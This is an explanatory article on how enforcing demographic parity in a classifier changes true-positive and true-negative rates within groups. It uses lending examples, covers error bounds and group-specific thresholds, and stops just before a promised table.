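# How optimising a classifier for demographic parity shifts its true-positive and true-negative rates within groups

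## Demographic parity and the four outcomes of a yes-or-no prediction

Demographic parity is a fairness rule for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into yes and no. It requires the same share of every group to get a yes. For example, a bank that approves 70% of its male loan applicants must also approve 70% of its female applicants. Lenders, employers and advertisers already act on such predictions, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues observed in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2020), and so do some criminal courts. Parity is about the easiest test to apply to these systems, because it takes only a count of decisions by group. The main complaint against it is that this count leaves out whether the decisions were right. A lender that adjusts its approvals to satisfy parity will therefore usually also change how many good borrowers it accepts and how many bad risks it turns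 away within each group.

### One lender, two groups

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. A model gives each applicant a score, which estimates the probability that they will repay, and the lender approves everyone whose score is above a threshold. A positive prediction means that the applicant will repay and is approved, and a negative one means that they will default and are refused.

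Each decision can then turn out in four ways, which the Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* sets out in lending terms. A true positive is an applicant who gets the loan and repays it. A false positive gets the loan and defaults. A true negative gets no loan and would have defaulted, while a false negative gets no loan and would have repaid. The grid that holds the four counts is a confusion matrix. For group A, suppose it looks like this:

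| Group A | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 630 true positives | 120 false positives | 750 |
| Refused | 70 false negatives | 180 true negatives | 250 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A real bank can't fill in the whole "refused" row, because it never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid or defaulted. The Philadelphia Fed's researchers had to estimate those outcomes. The example assumes they are known.

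Group B has more people who would default than Group A does. In Group B, 500 people would repay and 500 would default. The lender approves 450 of those who would repay and refuses the other 50, and it approves 200 of those who would default and refuses the other 300.

Every rate in this subject is one count over another, and the bottom number decides what the rate is about.

| Rate | What divides by what | Group A | Group B |
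|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | would repay ÷ whole group | 70% | 50% |
| Approval rate | approved ÷ whole group | 75% | 65% |
| Refusal rate | refused ÷ whole group | 25% | 35% |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | approved who would repay ÷ all who would repay | 90% | 90% |
| False-negative rate | refused who would repay ÷ all who would repay | 10% | 10% |
| True-negative rate (TNR) | refused who would default ÷ all who would default | 60% | 60% |
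| False-positive rate | approved who would default ÷ all who would default | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | approved who would repay ÷ all approved | 84% | 69% |
| Negative predictive value | refused who would default ÷ all refused | 72% | 86% |

Several of these rates come in pairs that add up to 100%. A good borrower gets either a yes or a no, so TPR and the false-negative rate are one such pair, and two groups that match on one must match on the other. The approval rate and the refusal rate are another. If the lender raised group B's approval rate to group A's 75%, group B's refusal rate would fall to group A's 25%. Requiring equal approval rates is therefore the same as requiring equal refusal rates.

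The refusal rate is easy to confuse with the TNR and the negative predictive value. In group A the lender refuses 25% of all applicants (250 of 1,000), which is the refusal rate. It refuses 60% of the people who would default (180 of 300), which is the TNR. Of the people it refuses, 72% would have defaulted (180 of 250), which is the negative predictive value. The refusal rate is also called the "negative-prediction rate", which sounds much like "negative predictive value". Even the catalogue by Mitchell and colleagues swaps the loan illustrations for the positive and negative predictive values. Of these three quantities, demographic parity concerns only the refusal rate. In the example, the refusal rate is ten points higher in group B than in group A while the TNR is the same, so a reader who confuses the two will find a disparity where there is none, or miss one.

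Some datasets treat default, rather than repayment, as the positive outcome. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) codes a credit default as 1, even though FICO-type credit scores, the standard kind in the US, rise as risk falls. With default as the positive class, group A's TPR would be 60% and its TNR 90%, the reverse of the table, although the lender's decisions would be the same. Comparing published rates therefore requires checking which outcome each source codes as positive.

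### The exact demand and its looser forms

Write G for a person's group and Ŷ for the prediction, with 1 for approve and 0 for refuse. Demographic parity holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

for every pair of groups a and b, where the upright bar means "given". Other names for the same equation, according to *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), include statistical parity, independence, equal acceptance rate and group fairness. "Independence" is the most literal of them. Under exact parity, news that someone got a loan gives an observer no clue about that person's group.

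The equation does not include the true outcome, repayment or default. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons why someone might want to leave it out. Sometimes one decision is better for the person whatever happens later, as with release from detention or a place at college. Sometimes the decisions are on record but the outcome is hard to see or badly measured. For example, the public can learn a court's detention rates by race, but not how many of the detained would have offended if released. They also note that the first reason fits loans less well, because a loan to someone who cannot repay may damage that person's credit record.

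Few practitioners insist on exact equality, and two looser versions are in common use.

One version of demographic parity tolerates a gap between groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines parity "up to bias ε", which means that the distributions of outcomes in the two groups may differ by at most ε. With only two possible outcomes, that distance is the difference between the approval rates, which equals the difference between the refusal rates. The example lender has a gap of 0.10, so it passes if ε is 0.10 and fails if ε is 0.05. The choice of ε also affects how much a parity constraint reduces the decision-maker's performance on its own objective. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) treats the tolerated gap as something practitioners can trade against that loss.

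The other version is a ratio. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance.

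A gap test and a ratio test can give different results. Approval rates of 5% and 3% differ by only two points, which most tolerances would allow, but their ratio is 60%, which fails the four-fifths rule. The ratio also depends on whether approvals or refusals are compared, whereas exact parity and a tolerated gap give the same result for both. The example lender's approval rates of 65% and 75% have a ratio of 87% and pass, but its refusal rates of 35% and 25% have a ratio of 71%, which would fail. A lender that approves 95% of one group and 80% of another also passes the four-fifths rule on approvals, even though it refuses the second group four times as often.

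Parity can also apply within strata, so that approval rates must be equal across groups only among people who are alike in some respect, such as income band. If the strata are defined by the true outcome, this becomes equalised odds, which requires equal TPR and equal TNR across groups. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPR. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed both criteria as replacements for parity. The example lender satisfies equalised odds, with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 60% in both groups, but misses parity by ten points. When base rates differ, only a classifier with no predictive power can satisfy both parity and equalised odds.

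### From hiring tests to machine learning

American employment law used a version of parity well before computer scientists did. *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned an employer that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. The Supreme Court held that Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, prohibits requirements that fall more heavily on one race and have no significant relation to job performance, whatever the employer intended. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule.

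Falling short of the four-fifths threshold was never an automatic violation. The guidelines let an employer keep a test with adverse impact if it could validate the test, for instance with data showing that scores correlate with job performance. Demographic parity as a mathematical constraint has no such exception. A classifier violates it whenever approval rates differ between groups, even if its score predicts repayment very well.

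The guidelines may not last. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. It objected to the part that most resembles demographic parity, liability for unequal results alone, which it said amounts to "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate" and pushes employers into race-based decisions. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported in July that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule rescinding the guidelines in November 2026, and stressed that Title VII's own disparate-impact provision would stay in force. The proposal has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

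Computer scientists came to the problem through data mining. Hardt and colleagues credit Pedreshi and others with an early approach, from 2008, that used logical rules to look for discrimination, and they cite papers from 2009 onwards that use some form of parity. They also explain that deleting race or sex from the data does not work, because other features, alone or in combination, reveal the deleted attribute. Parity avoids this problem because it depends only on the results.

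"Fairness Through Awareness" (Dwork et al., 2012) did much to establish the definition of demographic parity, though it introduced parity largely to argue that it was not enough. Parity fixes what share of each group gets a yes, but not which people get it. The paper reports that some firms, knowing auditors would check whether they interviewed enough minority candidates, took less care to invite the strongest ones. These firms met the required percentages and could then use the weak interviews to justify future discrimination. Ignorance can do the same damage. In another of the paper's examples, an organisation looks for talent among economics students, unaware that in one group the most talented go into engineering. It selects from that group at the rate parity requires but picks the wrong people.

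They also saw that parity could conflict with another reasonable principle, that people with similar prospects should get similar treatment. In their example, there are two loan advertisements, one with better terms, and nearly all members of a minority have low credit scores. Parity requires the minority to see the better offer as often as everyone else does. The similar-treatment principle requires majority members with the same low scores to see it as often as the minority does. To preserve parity, the majority's high scorers must then see it at that same rate, so everyone has the same chance of seeing it whatever their score. Their proposed solution was to keep parity and enforce the similar-treatment principle strictly within each group, but relax it between groups.

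### Where a modeller can enforce it

A modeller who wants parity can work on the training data, on the training objective or on the finished scores.

Changes to the data are made before training, so that the model can no longer learn the connection between group and outcome. Hardt and colleagues describe a method by Zemel and others that re-encodes each record to be independent of group while keeping as much other information as possible. Changes to the objective make the training procedure search for the most useful classifier that satisfies parity or comes within the tolerated gap, which is roughly how Dwork and colleagues set up their solution. Changes to the finished scores leave the model as it is and give each group its own threshold, so the lender must know each applicant's group when deciding.

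## Why equal refusal rates force errors when base rates differ

Whichever of these methods a modeller uses, a group's refusal rate depends on the share of its applicants who would default, and on how often the lender refuses those who would default and those who would repay. When that share is larger in one group, the lender can equalise the refusal rates in only two ways. It can refuse one or both kinds of applicant at different rates in the two groups, or it can stop distinguishing between the two kinds.

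### One equation for two rates

For any group with base rate π,

refusal rate = (1 − π) · TNR + π · (1 − TPR)

Here (1 − π) · TNR is the share of the whole group who would default and whom the lender refuses, and π · (1 − TPR) is the share who would repay but whom it refuses. In group A of the running example, 30% would default and the lender refuses 60% of them, or 18% of the group. The other 70% would repay and it refuses 10% of them, or 7% of the group. These add up to the 25% in the table. For group B, the sum is 30% plus 5%, or 35%. Both groups have a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 60%, so the ten-point difference in refusals comes entirely from the different shares of applicants who would repay.

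Now hold the refusal rate fixed and solve for the TNR:

TNR = (refusal rate − π) / (1 − π) + [π / (1 − π)] · TPR

This is a straight line whose slope, π/(1 − π), is the odds that a member of the group would repay. The slope is positive, so TPR and TNR rise or fall together. This happens because a lender with a fixed number of refusals can change its decisions only by swapping approved applicants with refused ones. Suppose it approves one good borrower in group A whom it had refused, and refuses one bad risk whom it had approved. TPR rises by 1/700 and TNR by 1/300, so the change in TNR is 700/300, or about 2.33, times as large, which is group A's slope.

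The ordinary trade-off, in which a stricter lender catches more defaulters but loses more good borrowers, comes from changing the number of refusals. When that number is fixed, both rates measure how well the lender picks the people to refuse, so they rise or fall together.

At a refusal rate of 25%, group A's line covers a wide range of TPRs and TNRs. If all 250 refusals fall on people who would repay, the TPR is 64% and the TNR is zero. If they all fall on people who would default, the TPR is 100% and the TNR is 83%. A lender that refuses a quarter of applicants by lottery has a TPR of 75% and a TNR of 25%, and the example lender has 90% and 60%. All four cases would pass a parity test with a target of 25%, because parity fixes only one linear combination of TPR and TNR, and both rates can still vary.

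This matters to auditors who can see decisions but not outcomes. In Dutch practice, a common test compares a group's share of the people a system selects with its share of the population. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove that this comparison is equivalent to demographic parity, and report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires it when profiling picks people for closer investigation. Equal selection rates alone don't show whether TPR and TNR match across groups, and selection rates can differ even when both match exactly, as with the example lender. Bargh and colleagues advise auditors to check for a difference in base rates, or at least estimate one, before interpreting the result.

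### Why parity and equalised odds clash

The proof that parity and equalised odds conflict when base rates differ takes only a few lines. The approval rate is π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR, where FPR, the false-positive rate, is 1 − TNR. Collecting the terms in π gives

approval rate = FPR + π · (TPR − FPR)

Suppose equalised odds holds, so that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtract group B's equation from group A's, and the lone FPR cancels:

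difference in approval rates = (π_A − π_B) · (TPR − FPR)

Parity requires the left side to be zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero, which means either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, people who would repay and people who would default have the same chance of a loan, so the decision carries no information about repayment. For the example lender, the product is 0.20 × 0.50, a ten-point difference in approvals. Mitchell and colleagues credit the result to Barocas and others, in a version that covers scores as well as yes-or-no decisions.

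Bargh and colleagues show the same thing with geometry. At a given refusal rate, each group's possible pairs of TPR and TNR form a line whose slope depends on the group's base rate. Lines for groups with different base rates cross only once, at the TPR and TNR that a lottery would produce. At a refusal rate of 25%, the lines for groups A and B cross at a TPR of 75% and a TNR of 25%. A lender that does better than a lottery is beyond the crossing on both lines, so it can't have the same TPR and TNR in both groups. If it keeps a TPR of 90% in both, its TNR must be 60% in group A and 40% in group B.

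They also work through the example of an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer review. It has 6,000 applications from experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, a tenth of whom would. The table shows four ways the bank could operate, with the figure for experienced workers first.

| What the bank equalises | TPR | TNR | Share preselected |
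|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by lottery | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| TPR and TNR | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% | 43% / 34% |
| TPR and share preselected | 70% / 70% | 90% / 74% | 30% / 30% |
| TNR and share preselected | 45% / 80% | 70% / 70% | 35% / 35% |

Only the lottery matches the two groups on all three columns, and it is worthless to the bank. The two rows below equalised odds show the errors that parity causes. Few young workers would repay, so to preselect 30% of them the bank must also preselect about a quarter of those who would not repay, compared with a tenth of the experienced workers who would not. If it also requires the same TNR for both groups, it must reject more than half of the experienced workers who would repay.

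A lender might hope to escape by coming close to both criteria without meeting either exactly. There is a limit on that too. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that in each group

TPR − FPR ≤ (approval gap + error-rate gap) / base-rate gap

where the error-rate gap is the larger of the differences between the groups in TPR and in FPR. TPR minus FPR is a simple measure of how well the decisions separate good borrowers from bad risks. It is zero for a lottery and 100 points for a perfect classifier. The example lender has an approval gap of 10 points, no error-rate gap and a base-rate gap of 20 points, so the limit is 50 points, which is exactly what it achieves. If it had to bring its approval gap down to 4 points and could let TPR or FPR differ by no more than 2, it could not do better than 30 points. The further apart the base rates are, the more a given tolerance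 costs in predictive power.

### A floor under the errors

A lender may not care about equalised odds. If it drops that criterion and keeps only parity, it still has to make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any classifier that satisfies parity obeys

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

where a group's error rate is its false positives and false negatives together, divided by everyone in the group. The result does not depend on the algorithm or on the data available to it.

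Within a single group, the approval rate can differ from the base rate (the share who would repay) only because of errors. A false positive adds one person to the approved but not to those who would repay, and a false negative does the opposite. A correct decision adds a person to both counts or to neither. The two rates therefore differ by at most the group's error rate. Demographic parity gives two groups the same approval rate, so each group's base rate lies within its own error rate of that shared figure. This means the gap between the two base rates is at most the sum of the two error rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more.

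A perfect classifier illustrates the bound because parity causes every error it makes. Suppose group A's base rate stays at 70%, group B's falls to 40%, and the lender knows exactly who would repay. Without a parity rule, the lender refuses only the 300 people in group A and the 600 in group B who would default, so it makes no mistakes. A parity rule then requires it to refuse 45% of each group.

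| | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 30% | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| TPR | 100% | 78.6% | 100% | 100% |
| TNR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Error rate | 0% | 15% | 0% | 15% |

After refusing everyone in group A who would default, the lender must still refuse 150 people who would repay, so the TPR falls to 550 out of 700. In group B it must approve 150 people who would default, so the TNR falls to 450 out of 600. The two groups' error rates add up to 30%, which is the gap between their base rates. A better model could not reduce these errors, because this one already makes perfect predictions.

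Equalised odds imposes no such floor, because a perfect classifier satisfies it, with a TPR and a TNR of 100% in both groups. Approval rates can differ between groups under equalised odds, but Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) proved in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that this gap is never larger than the gap in base rates. The product formula above gives the same bound, since TPR − FPR can't exceed 1.

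Zhao and Gordon show that if a looser form of parity lets approval rates differ by some amount, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap minus that amount. With a tolerance of ten points, the perfect lender could refuse 40% of group A and 50% of group B. It would then have an error rate of 10% in each group, for a sum of 20 points.

The bound cannot be improved in general, because some cases meet it exactly. In Zhao and Gordon's extreme example, everyone in one group has a positive outcome and nobody in the other does. A classifier that approves everyone satisfies parity but is right about every member of the first group and wrong about every member of the second, so the two groups' error rates add up to 100%, which equals the gap in base rates. In the later journal version of *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2022) built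 a classifier that reaches the best accuracy parity allows. It starts from the most accurate unconstrained classifier for each group and makes some of its decisions at random. For three or more groups, there is no simple formula for the lowest possible error, but a computer can find it by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

For real models the bound is often too weak to be much use. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. In the data 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did, a gap of 19.7 points. Before any correction, the network's error rates for men and women already added up to 27.5%, above that gap, so the bound did not imply that parity would add any error. They then added an adversary, a second network trained to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal features,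 and penalised the first network when that prediction was accurate. A fairly strong penalty cut the difference in positive prediction rates between men and women from 18.9 points to 3.2 and raised the summed error rates to 29.5%. A penalty ten times as strong cut the difference only to 2.8 points but raised the summed error rates to 36.0%. Most of that last increase probably came from the training method, not from parity.

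The bound also doesn't determine how the errors are divided between the groups. The perfect lender could have refused 30% of both groups, which would have put all 30 points of error in group B. Zhao and Gordon note that the bound weighs the two groups equally whatever their sizes, whereas a lender's overall error rate weighs them by size. If group B made up a tenth of the applicants, the overall error rate would be only 3%, and a report that did not break errors down by group would not show the 30% error rate in group B.

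The bound also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, though refusing a good borrower and approving a bad risk harm the applicant in different ways and cost the lender different amounts. An "error" here means only a mismatch with the recorded outcome. If the records make one group's repayment look worse than it was, part of the base-rate gap is an artefact and some of the counted errors are actually correct decisions.

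### Equal base rates, unequal information

Differences in base rates are not the whole problem, because refusal rates can differ, and parity can still reduce accuracy, even when base rates are identical. Bargh and colleagues come close to treating unequal base rates as the whole problem when they recommend tackling the social causes, after which parity and equalised odds would no longer conflict.

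Suppose 600 of every 1,000 people would repay in both groups, but the lender has good information only about group A. In group A, 600 people have a score of 90% and 400 have a score of 15%. These scores are accurate, so 540 of the high scorers and 60 of the low scorers would repay. Nobody in group B has a credit history, so the lender gives everyone there the group average of 60%, which is accurate for the group as a whole. The lender refuses 40% of group A at a threshold of either 50% or 70%, but it refuses nobody in group B at 50% and everybody at 70%, so the refusal rates differ at both thresholds.

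At the lower threshold, group A has a TPR of 90%, a TNR of 85% and an error rate of 12%. Group B has a TPR of 100%, a TNR of zero and an error rate of 40%. To equalise refusals at 40%, the lender has to refuse 400 people in group B, and it can only choose them by lottery. Group B's TPR then drops to 60%, its TNR rises to 40%, and its error rate rises to 48%. The lender could instead approve everyone in group A, but that would raise A's error rate from 12% to 40%. Zhao and Gordon's floor is zero here because the groups have the same base rate, yet even the option that adds less error raises group B's error rate by eight percentage points.

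When base rates are equal, some classifier satisfies both parity and equalised odds, but not every classifier that satisfies parity also satisfies equalised odds. Two groups with the same base rate and the same refusal rate lie on the same line, here with a slope of 1.5. After the lottery, group A has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 85%, while group B has a TPR of 60% and a TNR of 40%. To give both groups the same TPR and TNR at this refusal rate, the lender would have to ignore what it knows about group A and choose its refusals there by lottery too. Unequal base rates are therefore enough to create the problem, but other things can also create it.

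### Why a longer checklist does not settle it

Demographic parity alone can permit very different treatment within groups, and Matsui Smola and Smola proved that adding any finite list of other criteria, such as equal TPR or equal average scores, does not fully solve the problem. In their framework, a criterion is a quantity computed from each person's data, and a model meets the criterion if the quantity has the same average in both groups. For demographic parity, the quantity is 1 for each person the model approves and 0 for everyone else. They showed that if the two groups' data differ in any way, a model that meets every criterion on a finite list always fails some other criterion.

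The proof represents the whole difference between the two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion is met when its direction is at right angles to the arrow. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions, so an arrow of nonzero length can be at right angles to all of them, and the criterion that points along the arrow then fails. For example, a lender might find that two groups have the same average income, although incomes in one group are bunched together and in the other widely spread. Checking the spread as well would reveal this difference but miss others. Unlike the conflict between parity and equalised odds, this result holds even when base rates are equal.

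Matsui Smola and Smola treat this clash as a special case of a wider pattern. Checking a score for every possible difference between groups takes infinitely many conditions, and they consider three such sets. The first amounts to demographic parity at every threshold, the second amounts to equalised odds at every threshold, and the third requires a given score to mean the same chance of repayment in both groups. Each set can hold on its own, but when base rates differ, a useful score can satisfy two of them only if it predicts perfectly.

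A lender may have less reason to worry than the theorem's title suggests, because the criterion that is sure to fail need not have any bearing on fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether the leftover difference matters depends on the application. They also note that an auditor who cares about only a limited family of criteria, such as the group averages of twenty features, can check just those. On real data, the number of criteria needed to shrink the leftover difference varied widely. They measured the difference on a squared scale and chose the most informative general-purpose criteria for each dataset. Reducing it to 10% of its original size took 12 criteria for men and women in the 1994 census data, two for Black and white people in records of US defendants, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in Californian census data. A single criterion built from the difference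 itself did better in every dataset, leaving between 0.6% and 4%.

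## How group thresholds move the true-positive and true-negative rates

The limits above apply to any classifier that satisfies parity, but they don't determine which applicants a lender should start approving or refusing to reach it. The standard method keeps the model's scores unchanged and gives each group its own threshold. Raising a group's threshold lowers its TPR and raises its TNR, and lowering the threshold does the reverse. The size of these changes depends on where the thresholds are set.

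### The most accurate rule under parity

Suppose the scores are accurate, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 would repay. Approving someone with score s is correct with probability s, and refusing them is correct with probability 1 − s. Approving rather than refusing them therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2s − 1, which is positive only when s is above 0.5. A lender that maximises correct decisions approves everyone above 0.5 and refuses everyone below, whatever their group.

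Most lenders lose more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan, so they would start from a threshold above 0.5. In general, if c is the cost of a yes relative to the benefit of a correct yes, the best unconstrained rule is to say yes whenever the score is above c. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that maximising accuracy is the special case where c is 0.5.

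Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out how parity changes this rule. They studied decisions to detain defendants before trial, using scores for the risk of violent crime, but the argument also applies to loans. Parity fixes only the share of each group that the lender approves. If the lender refused someone in group A with a score of 0.8 and approved someone in group A with a score of 0.6, it could swap the two, keep the same approval rate and make better decisions on average. So it should approve the highest-scoring people in each group, which means one threshold per group. The lender still has to choose the shared approval rate. Each increase in that rate adds people with lower scores, so the benefit of approving more keeps shrinking and only one rate is best.

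The swap argument depends on the lender's goal and on how it measures fairness. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) covers a much wider range of goals and fairness measures. It proves that the best rules still use one threshold per group, but that in some cases they accept the people below a group's threshold instead of those above it. This can't happen when the lender maximises accuracy under demographic parity, because accepting a higher scorer in place of a lower scorer from the same group always raises accuracy.

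The thresholds themselves come from comparing two ways to close the gap. Let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of all applicants and T_A and T_B their thresholds, and suppose group A has the higher approval rate. The lender can narrow the gap by one percentage point if it refuses another 1% of group A, choosing the people just above T_A. That costs p_A · (2T_A − 1) points of overall accuracy. Or it can approve another 1% of group B, choosing the people just below T_B, at a cost of p_B · (1 − 2T_B) points. If one of these were cheaper, the lender would gain by doing more of it and less of the other. At the best thresholds the two costs are therefore equal. Calling the shared value t,

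p_A · (2T_A − 1) = p_B · (1 − 2T_B) = t

and so

T_A = 1/2 + t / (2p_A)  and  T_B = 1/2 − t / (2p_B)

The lender starts at t = 0, where both thresholds are 0.5, and raises t until the approval rates match. In *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022), Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng proved this formula, including for cases where many applicants share a score, and turned it into an algorithm called FairBayes, which trains an ordinary model to produce scores and then searches for t. The search is quick because the difference between the groups' approval rates moves in only one direction as t rises. The same thresholds appear in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024).

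The smaller group's threshold moves further because group size is in the denominator. Misjudging 1% of a small group adds fewer errors to the total than misjudging 1% of a large one. If the groups are the same size, the two thresholds move the same distance in opposite directions. If group A made up 90% of applicants, group B's threshold would move nine times as far as group A's, and the shared refusal rate would be closer to group A's original rate.

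Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, reached the same result by subtracting a reward for fairness, with weight λ, from the classifier's cost. The threshold is c + λ(1 − c̄) for the group that the lender treats more strictly and c − λc̄ for the other. When the fairness measure is the difference in approval rates, c̄ is the first group's share of applicants. Each group's threshold then moves in proportion to the size of the other group, which gives the same ratio as the formula above.

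### What one applicant does to each rate

A threshold changes TPR and TNR one applicant at a time. A group of N people contains πN who would repay and (1 − π)N who would default. If the lender approves one more person with score s, that person is a good borrower with probability s. On average, the approval adds

s / (πN) to the TPR, and takes (1 − s) / ((1 − π)N) from the TNR.

Adding up the first expression over everyone the lender approves gives the TPR. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use this to estimate a group's TPR from scores, without knowing who repaid. The method works only if the scores are accurate. If the model overrates a group, the estimate for that group will be wrong.

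Approving an applicant usually changes the TPR and the TNR by different amounts. The size of the TPR change divided by the size of the TNR change equals the applicant's odds of repaying divided by the group's odds. The two changes are therefore equal when the applicant's score equals the group's base rate. In a group with a base rate of 70%, approving someone with a score of 0.9 changes the TPR almost four times as much as the TNR, while approving someone with a score of 0.4 changes the TNR three and a half times as much as the TPR.

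### A worked example

In this example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each group, with the same base rates as in the earlier perfect-lender example: 70% in group A and 40% in group B. Unlike the perfect lender, this one can only sort applicants into four score bands.

| Score | Group A | would repay | would default | Group B | would repay | would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 | 405 | 45 | 150 | 135 | 15 |
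| 0.7 | 350 | 245 | 105 | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 450 | 45 | 405 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves the top two bands, which contain 800 people in group A and 350 in group B. The refusal rates are 20% and 65%, so the lender has to close a gap of 45 percentage points, or 450 people, to reach demographic parity.

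The lender should start with the changes that lose the fewest correct decisions on average. Approving someone in group B with a score of 0.4 loses 0.2 (1 − 2 × 0.4), refusing someone in group A with a score of 0.7 loses 0.4, and approving someone in group B with a score of 0.1 loses 0.8. So the lender first approves all 200 people in group B's 0.4 band. It then needs another 250 changes, and the ones left that lose the least are in group A's 0.7 band.

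The lender now refuses 45% of each group. Group B's threshold is 0.3, between its 0.4 and 0.1 bands. Group A's is 0.7, the score shared by a band of 350 people. Only 100 of them can have a loan, so the lender has to choose them by lottery. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid lotteries by assuming that no two applicants tie, and a finer score would make large ties rare. In the formula, t is 0.2, and because each group is half of the applicants, both thresholds move by 0.2.

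Any shared refusal rate satisfies parity, but 45% gives the highest accuracy. If the lender approved one more person in each group, it would gain 0.4 correct decisions in group A and lose 0.8 in group B. If it approved one fewer in each, it would lose 0.4 in group A and gain only 0.2 in group B.

| | Group A, one threshold | Group A, parity | Group B, one threshold | Group B, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
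| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.7, with a lottery | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Refusal rate | 20% | 45% | 65% | 45% |
| TPR | 92.9% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| TNR | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 80% | 76% |
| Default rate among the approved | 18.8% | 13.6% | 21.4% | 35.5% |

In group A, the 250 newly refused people include 175 who would repay and 75 who would default, so the TPR falls from 650 out of 700 to 475 out of 700 and the TNR rises from 150 out of 300 to 225 out of 300. In group B, the 200 newly approved people include 80 who would repay and 120 who would default, so the TPR rises from 275 out of 400 to 355 out of 400 and the TNR falls from 525 out of 600 to 405 out of 600. The two rates change by the same amount within each group, 25 percentage points in A and 20 in B, only because the people whose decisions change in this example have scores equal to their group's base rate.

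Demographic parity reverses both the TPR gap and the TNR gap between the groups. Under a single threshold, good borrowers in group A are 24 percentage points more likely to get a loan than good borrowers in group B, but under parity they are 21 points less likely. Group B's TNR goes from 37.5 points higher than group A's to 7.5 points lower.

Not every set of scores produces a reversal in both rates. But if group A has the higher base rate and the decisions in group B are better than random, parity requires group B to have a higher TPR, a higher false-positive rate, or both. If group A's TPR and false-positive rate were both at least as high as group B's, its larger share of good borrowers would give it a higher approval rate, and the lender would not have parity.

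The default rate among approved borrowers also changes. In group A it falls from 18.8% to 13.6%, because the lender now refuses people from the lower of its two approved bands. In group B it rises from 21.4% to 35.5%, because the new borrowers have a 60% chance of default. The lender now refuses some applicants in group A with a 70% chance of repaying while approving applicants in group B with a 40% chance. Across both groups, it approves 50 fewer people, with 95 fewer who repay and 45 more who default.

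Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 73%, with group A losing 10 percentage points and group B losing 4. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 30%, the gap in base rates. They already added up to 40% under a single threshold, so the bound would not have predicted this loss. Parity raised the sum to 54%.

The perfect lender with the same base rates lost 15 points of accuracy under parity, about twice as much as the lender with four bands, even though it had a smaller gap in refusal rates to close. Every decision it changed became wrong, while the lender with four bands changed decisions about people whose repayment was in doubt. A more accurate model can therefore lose more accuracy under parity.

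Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested the rule on records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They fixed the overall detention rate at 30%, so that parity could change only who was detained. A single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Under parity, 17% of the detained defendants were people whom the single threshold would have released. The same number of higher-risk defendants went free, and the estimated violent crime among released defendants rose by 9%. The estimate uses arrests for violent crime within two years, an imperfect record of crime.

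### The cost of each further step

A tolerance can preserve a lot of accuracy, because the lender raises t only until the gap is small enough. If the single threshold already meets the tolerance, the lender changes nothing and loses no accuracy. The table shows the example lender's figures from a single threshold to full parity, with group A's figure first in each pair.

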